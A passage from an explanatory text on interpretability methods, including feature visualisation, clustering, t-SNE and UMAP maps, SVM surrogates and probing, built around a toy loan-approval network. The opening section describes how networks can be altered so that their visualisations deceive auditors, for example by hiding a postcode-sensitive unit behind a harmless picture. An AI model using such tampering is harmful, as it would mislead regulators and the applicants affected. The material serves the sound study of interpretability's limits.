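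Researchers connected two units in Inception-V1, an older image classifier, to a new output unit through two gates. One of the two units responds to feathers and the other to donuts. They also trained a small classifier to distinguish natural photographs from the synthetic images generated during a search for the input that most strongly activates a unit. The classifier was right 99.49 per cent of the time, because the search starts from noise and its images never come to resemble photographs. When the input is a photograph, the classifier pushes the donut gate below zero, its ReLU returns 0, and only the feather signal gets through. When the input is synthetic, the feather gate closes instead. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in ordinary use, but a search for its strongest input produces a donut.

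The researchers could shuffle all the pictures, or make them show the *Mona Lisa*, by repeating this circuit for every unit in the last layer. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent.

Their other method needed no classifier. They added computations to ResNet-50 that return exactly 0 for natural images but large values for the much stronger activations that the search reaches. All 512 units of one layer then had nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change. Geirhos and colleagues thought such tampering might rarely be plausible in practice, but concluded that a regulator who did not train the model should not rely on these pictures to audit it. A bank could use the same method to give its auditor a harmless-looking picture of a unit that responds to postcodes.

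### Ordinary networks and the limits of an extreme

Most networks contain no such trap, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. If a picture for the class "cat" shows how the network processes cats, it should produce activations similar to those that photographs of cats produce. They measured this similarity at each layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

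The synthetic pictures scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a picture made for "cat" produced activations about as similar to those from real cats as a photograph of a pizza did. The scores rose only in the last third. The test covered one network and one way of making the pictures, but the combination was widely used, and the result is evidence against treating such pictures as accounts of how a network handles real photographs.

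*VITAL* can be seen as a response to this kind of mismatch. Görgün and colleagues adjust an image until its activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real reference images, rather than adjusting it to maximise one activation. ResNet-50 assigned 99.90 per cent of the resulting pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.43 per cent for MACO, a leading earlier method. The pictures are far more recognisable, but they depend on the choice of reference images as well as on the network.

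Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit that no improvement in the search can remove. Suppose someone knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them, and wants to predict the activation for a new input. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. Their theorem states that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule there is a unit with the same extreme inputs and activations on which the rule's worst error is at least half the range.

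This holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained in the usual way to fit data, for piecewise linear functions (which include ReLU networks), and for functions that only rise or only fall as an input increases. A second theorem shows that, for the same classes and for convex functions, the pictures cannot guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether a new activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees exist for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input. The pictures can also show which extreme is nearer for functions known to change slowly enough.

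We could replace the loan network's first unit with ReLU(0.5H + 0.5U). Both units reach their maximum of 1 at H = U = 1 and their minimum of 0 at H = U = 0, so an analyst could get identical pictures for them. But they lead to different decisions for an applicant with a short history, unused cards, missed payments and recent inquiries. The original unit adds nothing, so her score is −0.5 and the bank approves. The replacement has an activation of 0.5 and adds 2, which raises her score to 1.5, and the bank refuses.

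The theorems concern the worst case. Many pictures may still lead to good predictions, but the pictures alone can't show which ones do.

### Whether the pictures help people predict

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the pictures on people. Each trial used a photograph that strongly activates a unit of Inception-V1. Participants saw two copies of it, each with a square patch over a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. To choose, they needed an idea of which part of the photograph the activation depends on. Most groups had nine reference images for the unit to help them.

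| What participants had to go on | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures from activation maximisation | 67 or 68 per cent (the paper gives both) |
| Natural, mixed or partly blurred images | 66 to 67 per cent |
| No reference images | 60 per cent |
| Simple rule: choose the copy whose main object is uncovered | 63 per cent |

Participants scored seven or eight percentage points higher with the synthetic pictures than with no pictures, but no higher than with ordinary photographs. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the paid participants, so lack of effort does not explain the result.

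A later study of MACO, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), was more favourable. It used the same kind of task and included a control group without pictures. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the type of visualisation affected how often the 174 participants chose correctly. All the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a named class, which probably makes their pictures easier to interpret than those of inner units.

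*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer image models in a study with 377 participants. Participants saw a synthetic picture of a feature, nine real images that activate it strongly, and maps of where it was active in those images. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for an older type of model trained on labelled images, on a scale where 50 is chance.

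Participants in a companion task described features in words and rated their own confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, the model on which people had clicked least accurately. A picture poses the same danger to the refused applicant as a plausible but unfaithful letter, because it can leave her sure she understands a unit when she doesn't.

In Görgün and colleagues' study, 58 participants rated *VITAL*'s pictures well above those of earlier methods and described them more accurately. The tasks tested whether people could recognise what a picture shows or match it to real examples, not whether they could predict how the unit would respond when part of an image changed.

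### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of visualisation can accept most of this evidence and reply that the pictures are meant to suggest ideas. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend the pictures for exploration but not for confirmation, and always alongside other methods.

In an example from *VITAL*, some of the units in ResNet-50's last hidden layer that were most relevant to the class "pineapple" had pictures showing groups of fruit. Görgün and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned the setting of its training photographs, many of which show pineapples among other fruit. An engineer could test that by giving the network a pineapple on its own, a test she might never have thought of without the pictures.

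*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) turns this into a procedure in which an analyst treats a unit's apparent meaning as a hypothesis, builds inputs that contain the supposed concept, and checks whether the activation changes as predicted. Suppose she sees the loan network's picture, with H and U at 1, and guesses that the first unit responds to card use. She tries U = 1 with H = 0 and gets an activation of 0, so the guess is wrong. After further trials, she finds that the unit responds to a short history combined with high card use. As with the postcode unit, knowing what activates the unit does not show what it contributed to A's refusal.

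### Adding the unit's share in one decision

A picture of what a unit responds to can become part of a local explanation once someone has calculated how much that unit contributed to the decision. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined the two in an interface that showed that a network had detected a floppy ear and how much this raised the probability of "Labrador retriever".

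Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, developed the idea into a general method. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it backwards among the units and inputs. If unit i sends the amount zᵢⱼ (its activation times the weight) to unit j, whose total input is zⱼ, then i receives the share

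Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

of j's relevance Rⱼ. For A, the output's relevance is her score, 3.5. The first hidden unit sent 4 of the total of 3.5, so it receives (4 / 3.5) × 3.5 = 4. The other two receive 3 and 2.5, and the bias receives −6. These are the contributions that the display of activations left out. The inert postcode unit would receive nothing.

Concept relevance propagation then keeps one chosen unit's relevance, sets the relevance of the other units in its layer to 0, and continues backwards through the network. The 4 points from A's first unit go to H, U and the constant −1 inside the unit, and none go to D or I. For an image, the result is a map of where that unit's contribution came from.

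To show what the unit responds to, Achtibat and colleagues choose dataset examples in which it was most relevant to a particular outcome, rather than most active. This choice matters in deep networks. For example, filter 446 in an image classifier was active on a picture of a remote control because of the buttons, but received no relevance for the class "remote control". Filters for round buttons counted in favour of that class, and a filter for keyboard layouts counted against it. From activations alone, all of these filters would have seemed to support the decision.

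The shares also lead to testable predictions. For a photograph of a safe, the method attributed part of the classification to filters that responded to a watermark. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant of these filters and found that the watermark had helped the network recognise the safe but was not necessary.

In a user study, people judged from an explanation whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. With concept relevance propagation, they were right in 89.1 per cent of the cases where it had and 72.6 per cent of those where it had not. With Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces a single heat map, they were right in 74.9 and 52.6 per cent. Participants knew which flaw to look for, which a refused applicant would not. Participants also rated the more successful explanations the least clear.

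An explanation of this kind makes two claims, and either can be wrong when the other is right. The unit's share of the score is about this decision, and is only as good as the rule used to calculate it. The description of the unit is still global, and usually rests on someone's interpretation of a few examples. Suppose the bank tells B that one point of her score came from a unit, and illustrates the unit with its strongest examples, all customers who have used up their credit limit. The one point is correct, but B uses a quarter of her limit, and the examples would lead her to think the bank regarded her as having no credit left.

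## Clusters and two-dimensional maps

The bank's map compares A with other customers, and her dot lies among those of people who later defaulted. Analysts mainly make such comparisons with clustering algorithms, which sort customers into groups, and mapping algorithms, which draw them on a page so that similar customers tend to lie close together. Both can use either the customers' original data or the activations a network produces for them.

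### Sorting applicants with k-means

k-means, one of the best-known clustering algorithms, represents each group by a centre μ, the average of its members. For a chosen number of groups K, it looks for the centres that minimise

Σᵢ minₖ ‖xᵢ − μₖ‖²,

the sum of every point's squared distance from its nearest centre. The algorithm starts with K provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until no point changes group. Neither step can increase the sum, although a poor start can lead to a poor grouping.

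Four applicants are enough to try it on the loan network's hidden layer:

| Applicant | Hidden activations | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1) | 3.5 | Refusal |
| C, like A but with no recent inquiries | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | Refusal |
| E, like A but with unused cards | (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 | Approval |
| F, with all four inputs at 0 | (0, 0, 0) | −6 | Approval |

Suppose K is 2 and the centres start at A and F. C and E join A's group, because each is at squared distance 1 from A and 2 from F. The centre of A's group moves to (0.67, 1, 0.67), nobody changes group, and the algorithm stops. No other division of these four into two groups gives a smaller sum of squared distances to the group centres.

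The bank could now truthfully tell A that most people in her group were refused, but the same is true of E's group, and the lender approved E. C and E are both at distance 1 from A, but the lender decided differently on them because the first hidden unit has a larger outgoing weight than the third. K-means does not use those weights. If the bank ran k-means on the four original inputs instead, the groups would not depend on the network.

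An analyst might try to fix this by multiplying each activation by its outgoing weight before measuring distances. A is then 2.5 from C and 4 from E, so C, who was also refused, is closer. But B, who uses a quarter of her credit limit, has weighted activations of (1, 3, 2.5), so she is 1 from E and 3 from A. The lender refused B but approved E, her nearest neighbour, so applicants who are close together can still get different decisions.

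The inert postcode unit can even determine the clusters. Suppose its activation is 10 for the half of the applicants who live in one district and 0 for everyone else. The squared distance is then at least 100 between two people from different districts and at most 3 between two people from the same district. With K at 2, k-means splits the applicants by district, and a map of the same activations would probably show two islands. Moving A to the other district would put her in the other group, but her score would still be 3.5.

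### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

A hidden layer may have hundreds of units, so nobody can plot its activations directly. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), published in 2008, reduces them to two coordinates per point by matching neighbourhoods. For each point i, it turns distances in the original space into shares that add up to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

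where k runs over every point except i. A close neighbour gets a large share and a distant point almost none. The analyst sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the algorithm adjusts the width σᵢ for each point to match. It then averages the two directions, so that with n points each pair has the affinity pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

On the page, where the points have positions y, each pair gets a second affinity qᵢⱼ, proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). The algorithm moves the points by gradient descent to reduce

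Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ),

which is large when close neighbours end up far apart. Much of the original geometry is lost on the way. The widths σᵢ differ between crowded and sparse areas, so the spread of a group on the page is a poor guide to its spread in the data. Pairs that were far apart hardly count in the sum, so the gap between two islands is weak evidence of how different they are. Neither direction on the page stands for a feature such as card use.

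UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is a popular alternative to t-SNE. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) describes both methods in terms of attraction and repulsion between points. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, then pulls linked points together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. These shortcuts make UMAP fast, but they also make it minimise something other than its stated objective.

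Draganov and Dohn conjecture that two points close together on a UMAP map must have had largely overlapping neighbourhoods in the original data. They give theoretical and experimental support but no proof. Even if they are right, A would learn from the map only that she and the people around her dot have similar neighbours. Their own examples also suggest caution. The UMAP picture stayed much the same when they added a line of points at right angles to a flat sheet of points, but it varied significantly when they added 10 or 20 points to the surface of a rolled-up sheet without changing the sheet's shape.

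### Strong and weak clusters with the same picture

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that clear islands on a map are unreliable evidence of strong groups in the data, although people usually read them that way. The paper measures the strength of a grouping by its silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance from its own group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the grouping's score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when the groups hardly differ.

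Their theorem applies to any dataset whose groups each have at least two members. For any fraction ε above 0 and up to 1, there is another dataset with the same number of points whose silhouette score is ε times as high, and t-SNE has the same possible final pictures for both at every perplexity. A picture with two perfectly separated clusters, with a silhouette score of 1, can therefore be the best possible picture both for strongly clustered data and for data with almost no clusters.

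This happens because a factor cancels in the formula for p(j|i). Suppose a point has two neighbours, at squared distances 1 and 4. With 2σ² = 1, their shares are in the ratio e⁻¹ to e⁻⁴, or about 95 to 5 per cent. Adding 100 to both squared distances multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the shares don't change. But the distances change from 1 and 2 to about 10.05 and 10.20, so the farther neighbour goes from twice as far away as the nearer one to almost equally far. So t-SNE keeps the order of the neighbours but discards how much nearer one is than another.

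Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells with 50 measurements each. The impostor's clusters were much weaker than the original's, but the two maps were almost indistinguishable. The general construction can need nearly as many dimensions as there are points, so it would not normally fit into the loan network's three hidden activations. Large networks have far more hidden activations, and in many high-dimensional datasets the points are already almost equally far from one another.

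In that situation, a single extra point can also make clusters disappear from a map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared. If all points are at distance 1 from one another, their average is only about 0.71 from each of them, so the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point and takes up affinity that had held the groups together. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shape of its clusters considerably. For a bank, this means that one added record could change the map around A's dot without changing the network's decision on her.

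A t-SNE map can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that no final t-SNE map can show one point as extremely far from the rest, however extreme it is in the data. When they mapped 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the other records. Principal component analysis, an older method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, left the frauds mostly separate.

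The maps can still be useful despite these results. Earlier theorems show that t-SNE displays groups that are sufficiently well separated, and ignoring a constant added to all squared distances may help it filter out noise. But the strength of a grouping can't be inferred from how clear it looks on the map.

### Judging a network by its map

Researchers often map a network's activations to check whether it has learned the right features. Draganov and Dohn list 45 articles that do so. Researchers expect a good network to represent different classes differently, so its map should show separate clusters.

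They tested this by training an image classifier slowly on MNIST (handwritten digits) and mapping the activations of its last convolutional layer. Three of the four sets of maps came from networks with over 90 per cent accuracy, and the fourth came from a network with 72 per cent. Colleagues who looked at the t-SNE and UMAP pictures picked out the least accurate network about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time by guessing, so the pictures were of some use. But the test was informal, with no stated number of participants, and missing a fault this large half the time is a poor result for a check on a network.

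Maps can also hide the cases that most need explaining. *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2018) found that t-SNE tended to show well-separated clusters even when many points lay close to a classifier's decision boundary. When one image classifier could hardly decide whether 38 pictures showed a bird or a plane, t-SNE drew them on top of one another in a small area. Similarly, a map could hide an applicant with a score just above 0 in a cluster of clear refusals.

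Xu and colleagues proposed placing points by the probabilities the classifier gives to each class, so that borderline cases appear between the clusters. This ties the map to the model's outputs, but it still doesn't show the reasons for them. For example, B scores 0.5, and so does an applicant who is like A but has no missed payments. They would share a position on the map, although missed payments were essential to B's refusal and played no part in the other applicant's.

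### Regions where the network is exactly linear

Clustering is more relevant to a decision when the groups come from the network's own calculation. A ReLU unit outputs either its weighted sum or 0. If two inputs switch on the same units in every layer, the network applies the same chain of weighted sums to both, and that chain reduces to a single weighted sum. Picchiotti and Gori (2021) prove in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network* that the network is therefore exactly linear, apart from a constant, within each such group.

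All three of the loan network's hidden units are active for A. Her group contains everyone for whom H + U is more than 1 and both D and I are above 0. For them, the whole network reduces to

score = 4(H + U − 1) + 3D + 2.5I − 6 = 4H + 4U + 3D + 2.5I − 10.

This gives 3.5 for A and 0.5 for B, who is in the same group. When H + U is 1 or less, the first unit is off and the score is 3D + 2.5I − 6. Group membership now determines exactly how the network's score responds to changes in the inputs, as long as the applicant stays in the group.

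It still does not explain A's refusal. Everyone in the group shares the coefficients 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, and the lender approves some of these applicants, such as one with all four inputs at 0.6, whose score is −1.9. The coefficients can also give the wrong result when a change takes A out of the group. H and U each have a coefficient of 4, so setting both to 0 should lower her score by 8. It would fall by only 4, because the first unit switches off once H + U drops to 1.

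Picchiotti and Gori tried the method on a small network that had to learn a two-branch rule, in which the answer is v1 if v3 is true and v2 otherwise. Seven other variables were noise. The trained network was right every time, and its active units sorted the inputs into three groups. One contained the inputs for which the answer was "no". The other two matched the two branches, with a coefficient of 0 for v2 in one and for v1 in the other. When the researchers removed a training penalty that discouraged activity, the network solved the same task with eight groups, one for each combination of v1, v2 and v3. Two networks can therefore make the same decisions but group the inputs differently.

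On passenger data from the *Titanic*, a network with 77 per cent accuracy had three groups of passengers. Greater age raised the predicted chance of survival in one group, women travelling first class, and lowered it in the other two. An average over all passengers could have hidden that difference. Picchiotti and Gori acknowledge that larger networks may have very many groups, and that the coefficients are hard to interpret when the inputs are strongly correlated.

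An analyst who cannot inspect a model's units can still look for approximately linear regions using its inputs and predictions. In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues object to an earlier method that grouped nearby points and fitted a linear model to each group, because the model being explained can behave differently at points that are close together. They group points one feature at a time, partly by the local slope of the model's predictions. They then fit a linear surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original, to the points that share a region with the applicant on every feature. These regions are boxes, but the boundary in the loan network is the diagonal line H + U = 1, so a box that crosses it would mix applicants for whom card use matters with others for whom it does not.

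### Explaining why a point is in its cluster

A bank may want to know why k-means put A in one group and not the other. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, answer this by rewriting the finished clustering as a small neural network, with no further training. To test whether x belongs to cluster c, the new network calculates for each rival cluster k

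hₖ = 2(μ_c − μₖ) · x + ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ_c‖²,

which is the squared distance to the rival's centre minus the squared distance to c's own. If the smallest hₖ is positive, x belongs to c. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method of dividing an output backwards, can then split that margin among the input features.

With the two groups found earlier, A's margin over the rival group is 2.78. Each activation's share is its distance from the midpoint between the two centres, multiplied by its weight in the new network:

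| Hidden unit | Share in A's cluster assignment | Added to A's score |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(H + U − 1) | 0.89 | 4 |
| ReLU(D) | 1 | 3 |
| ReLU(I) | 0.89 | 2.5 |

Both columns are correct. Missed payments did most to put A in her cluster, while the combination of short history and high card use added most to her score. The first column is a local explanation of the clustering and would be the same if the bank changed the loan network's outgoing weights. It would explain A's treatment only if the bank used the clusters to make decisions, for example by charging each group a different interest rate.

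Explanations also help in judging a clustering. Kauffmann and colleagues clustered messages from 20 internet newsgroups by content, and the clusters matched the actual newsgroups rather poorly, scoring 32 per cent on a standard measure of agreement. But the highlighted words showed a sensible reason for grouping two messages from different newsgroups: both discussed software versions, with terms such as "DOS" and "windows".

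### Clustering the explanations

An auditor can cluster the explanations of many individual decisions instead of customers or activations. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) do this in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*. They use a method such as LIME to produce one attribution per input, a list that assigns each feature a share in that prediction. After dropping the signs and scaling each list so that its entries sum to 1, they compare lists by how they rank and weight the features. They then group the lists with k-medoids, a relative of k-means that represents each group by one of its actual members, the medoid.

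To test this, they generated data in which only feature A predicted the class for half the cases, and only feature B for the other half. The method split 2,000 test cases into groups of 953 and 1,047. Feature A had a weight of 0.93 in the medoid of the first group, and B had a weight of 0.95 in the medoid of the second. When A was the useful feature in 75 per cent of cases, the two groups held 72 and 28 per cent of the cases. Averaging over the whole dataset would have made both features look moderately useful and hidden that each was useless for many cases. On a mushroom dataset, however, the three groups had nearly the same top features, so the grouping added little.

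Dropping the signs can hide differences that matter in lending. If missed payments raise one applicant's score and a clean record lowers another's by the same amount, Ibrahim and colleagues' method treats the two contributions alike. An auditor could avoid this by applying the method only to refusals and checking the signs within each group.

Suppose a credit agency has mistakenly added other people's missed payments to several hundred files. Each refusal letter looks normal by itself. After clustering the attributions, the auditor might find an unexpectedly large group of refusals in which delinquency has the biggest share, check a sample of the files and discover the error. B would probably be in this group, since delinquency added more to her score than any other factor. But her missed payments may be real, and the auditor would have to check her own file to find out.

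## Support vector classifiers, probes and training examples

Clustering groups applicants without using the lender's decisions, whereas a support vector classifier is trained to find a boundary between labelled cases. The classifier could replace the bank's network and make the lending decisions, imitate the network's decisions, or read information out of the hidden layer. The same formula supports a different claim about A's refusal in each use.

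### The widest gap between two groups

Suppose each applicant i has inputs xᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is 1 for a refusal and −1 for an approval. A linear classifier calculates f(x) = w · x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a bias, and a positive result means refusal. If one straight boundary separates the two groups, many others usually do too. The maximum-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin classifier, uses the boundary with the widest empty strip around it. It solves

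minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

The constraints keep every applicant on the correct side and out of the strip. The strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the smallest weights give the widest strip. The applicants exactly on its edges are the support vectors. The solution has the form

w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ,

and, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows, only the support vectors contribute to this sum. Real data often have no boundary that separates the groups without error. For those cases Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, introduced a "soft margin", which tolerates some violations at a price that the analyst sets.

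If each of the loan network's inputs is either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible applicants. The network refuses three of them, who all have a short history and fully used cards, together with missed payments, recent inquiries or both. The hard-margin classifier for these 16 decisions is

f(x) = 4H + 4U + 2D + 2I − 9.

Its strip is about 0.32 wide and has five applicants on its edges, including C and E from the clustering example. The similarity in this table is the dot product xᵢ · x, which for on/off applicants is the number of inputs that both have at 1:

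| Support vector | Network's decision | αᵢ | Similarity to A | Added to A's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, like A but with no recent inquiries | Refusal | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Like A but with no missed payments | Refusal | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Like A but with neither | Approval | 12 | 2 | −24 |
| E, like A but with unused cards | Approval | 4 | 3 | −12 |
| Like A but with a long history | Approval | 4 | 3 | −12 |
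| Bias | | | | −9 |
| **f(A)** | | | | **3** |

### When the classifier makes the decision

If the bank had used this classifier instead of its network, the formula would be the whole decision process. A's result would be 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 − 9 = 3, where the first four terms are the exact contributions of her four features. The support vector calculation in the table also gives 3, but the bank would have no reason to send her that when it could list the four terms.

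The version with support vectors becomes necessary when the boundary is curved. The analyst then replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity, a kernel k:

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x).

A kernel gives the dot product that two applicants would have after a fixed transformation of their inputs, without computing the transformation. For example, a classifier with the kernel (xᵢ · x + 1)² is equivalent to a linear classifier on all the inputs, their squares and their pairwise products. One of those products is H × U, so this classifier could represent the combination of short history and high card use. With more inputs and higher powers, there are soon too many terms to read. Cortes and Vapnik note that a polynomial of degree 4 or 5 in 200 inputs can require a billion dimensions.

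Only the weighted sum of similarities remains readable. It is faithful, because it is how the classifier reaches its result, but it would help A very little. Under the common Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), similarity depends only on distance. C and E each differ from A in one feature, so they are equally similar to her, although one is a refusal and the other an approval. She could not tell from the sum which of her features to dispute. The sum could also be very long. Cortes and Vapnik found that support vectors made up as little as 3 per cent of the training data in real problems, but for a bank with 100,000 past customers that would still mean 3,000 terms, each based on another person's file.

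### When the classifier imitates the network

The bank uses the network, so the formula 4H + 4U + 2D + 2I − 9 is only a surrogate. Its fidelity is 100 per cent on the 16 on/off applicants, but its terms are not the reasons for the network's decisions.

The surrogate contains no interaction between features. For an applicant with unused cards, changing a short history to a long one lowers the surrogate's result by 4 but doesn't change the network's score. Both models approve her before and after the change, so comparing their decisions can't reveal the difference. The surrogate also gives missed payments and recent inquiries the same weight, whereas the network adds 3 for one and 2.5 for the other.

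Another linear formula, 4H + 4U + 3D + 2.5I − 10, fits the 16 decisions equally well. It is the network's exact formula for applicants who switch on all three hidden units. A letter based on this formula would rank missed payments above inquiries, while one based on the hard-margin classifier would rank them equally. Fidelity cannot be used to choose between the letters, because it measures only whether a formula's decisions match the network's, and both formulas match all 16.

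The surrogate also makes mistakes away from the cases used to fit it. For an applicant with a short history, card use of 0.8, no missed payments and recent inquiries (H = 1, U = 0.8, D = 0, I = 1), the surrogate's score is 4 + 3.2 + 2 − 9 = 0.2, a refusal. The network's score is 3.2 + 2.5 − 6 = −0.3, an approval. The surrogate would therefore give this applicant reasons for a refusal when the network had approved the application.

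The bank might not notice the problem even if it tested the surrogate on more applicants. If applicants were spread evenly over all possible values of the four inputs, the hard-margin surrogate would agree with the network on 98.8 per cent of them. But the network would refuse only about 5 per cent, so a surrogate that approved everyone would agree with it on 94.8 per cent. The hard-margin surrogate would approve about 12 per cent of the applicants whom the network refuses. Fidelity among refusals is more relevant than overall agreement because refused applicants are the ones who need the explanation.

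Van der Linden and colleagues note that when a surrogate is fitted to a whole model, making it simpler and more readable can make it follow a complex model less closely. Methods such as LIME address this by fitting a surrogate only around one input. The surrogate in the example of the 16 applicants has a separate problem, because it is readable and matches every decision it was fitted to but still misdescribes how H and U work.

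### Reading the hidden layer with a probe

An analyst who uses a support vector classifier as a probe trains it on the network's activations, labelled with some property of the case, such as the applicant's district. Suppose that in the version of the loan network with the extra postcode unit, that unit's activation is 10 for applicants from one district and 0 for everyone else, and both groups have the same mix of credit records. The hard-margin probe then has a weight of 0.2 on the postcode unit, weights of 0 on the other units, and a bias of −1. Its result is 1 for everyone in the district and −1 for everyone outside it.

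The probe is right every time, but the postcode unit has an outgoing weight of 0, so no decision uses the postcode. An auditor who cited the probe's accuracy as evidence that this network discriminates by postcode would be wrong.

A probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent. Among the on/off applicants, no linear probe can pick out those who have either missed payments or recent inquiries but not both, even though two activations together determine who they are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can decode it. It describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

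A more flexible probe, however, may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model of the time, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can do this only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task:

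| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the large one could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0).

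Other researchers have questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it looks little like language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has one fixed label in the control task, so the best model for that task only memorises labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.48 per cent on random labels, making it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other test of selectivity gave the opposite result.

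Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when the researchers patched them into a run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

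None of this helps with the postcode, because the hidden layer does contain the information that the linear probe detects. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created the same situation in language models. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. In one simple model, a probe still identified the tense of other sentences 82.2 per cent of the time, compared with 82.4 per cent when the model was trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

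Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which another system had learned from general text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the simple model from random vectors and trained it on ordinary pairs, the probe's accuracy on tense was 60.1 per cent, compared with 83.7 per cent with the pretrained vectors. A bank that builds its network on a bought-in model could find postcodes or ages in the hidden layer for the same reason.

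### Removing what the probe has found

To find out whether a network uses a property, an analyst can remove it from the activations and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with linear support vector machines. They trained one to predict the property from the activations h, took its weights w, and deleted that direction:

h ← h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

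They then trained another classifier on what remained and repeated the process until no classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they ran the rest of the network on the altered activations.

Deleting the postcode direction from the loan network's hidden layer sets the postcode unit to 0 and leaves every score unchanged. Deleting the delinquency direction lowers B's score from 0.5 to −2.5, which changes the decision from refusal to approval. It lowers A's score from 3.5 to 0.5, which is still a refusal. So the method can support a claim about one decision if the analyst applies it to that input. Published experiments usually report averages over a dataset, which describe the network in general.

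Elazar and colleagues tested six grammatical properties in the language model BERT. A probe identified where a phrase started with 85.1 per cent accuracy, but removing that information only changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. When they removed information about grammatical relations between words, accuracy fell from 94.1 to 7.1 per cent. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property affected word prediction.

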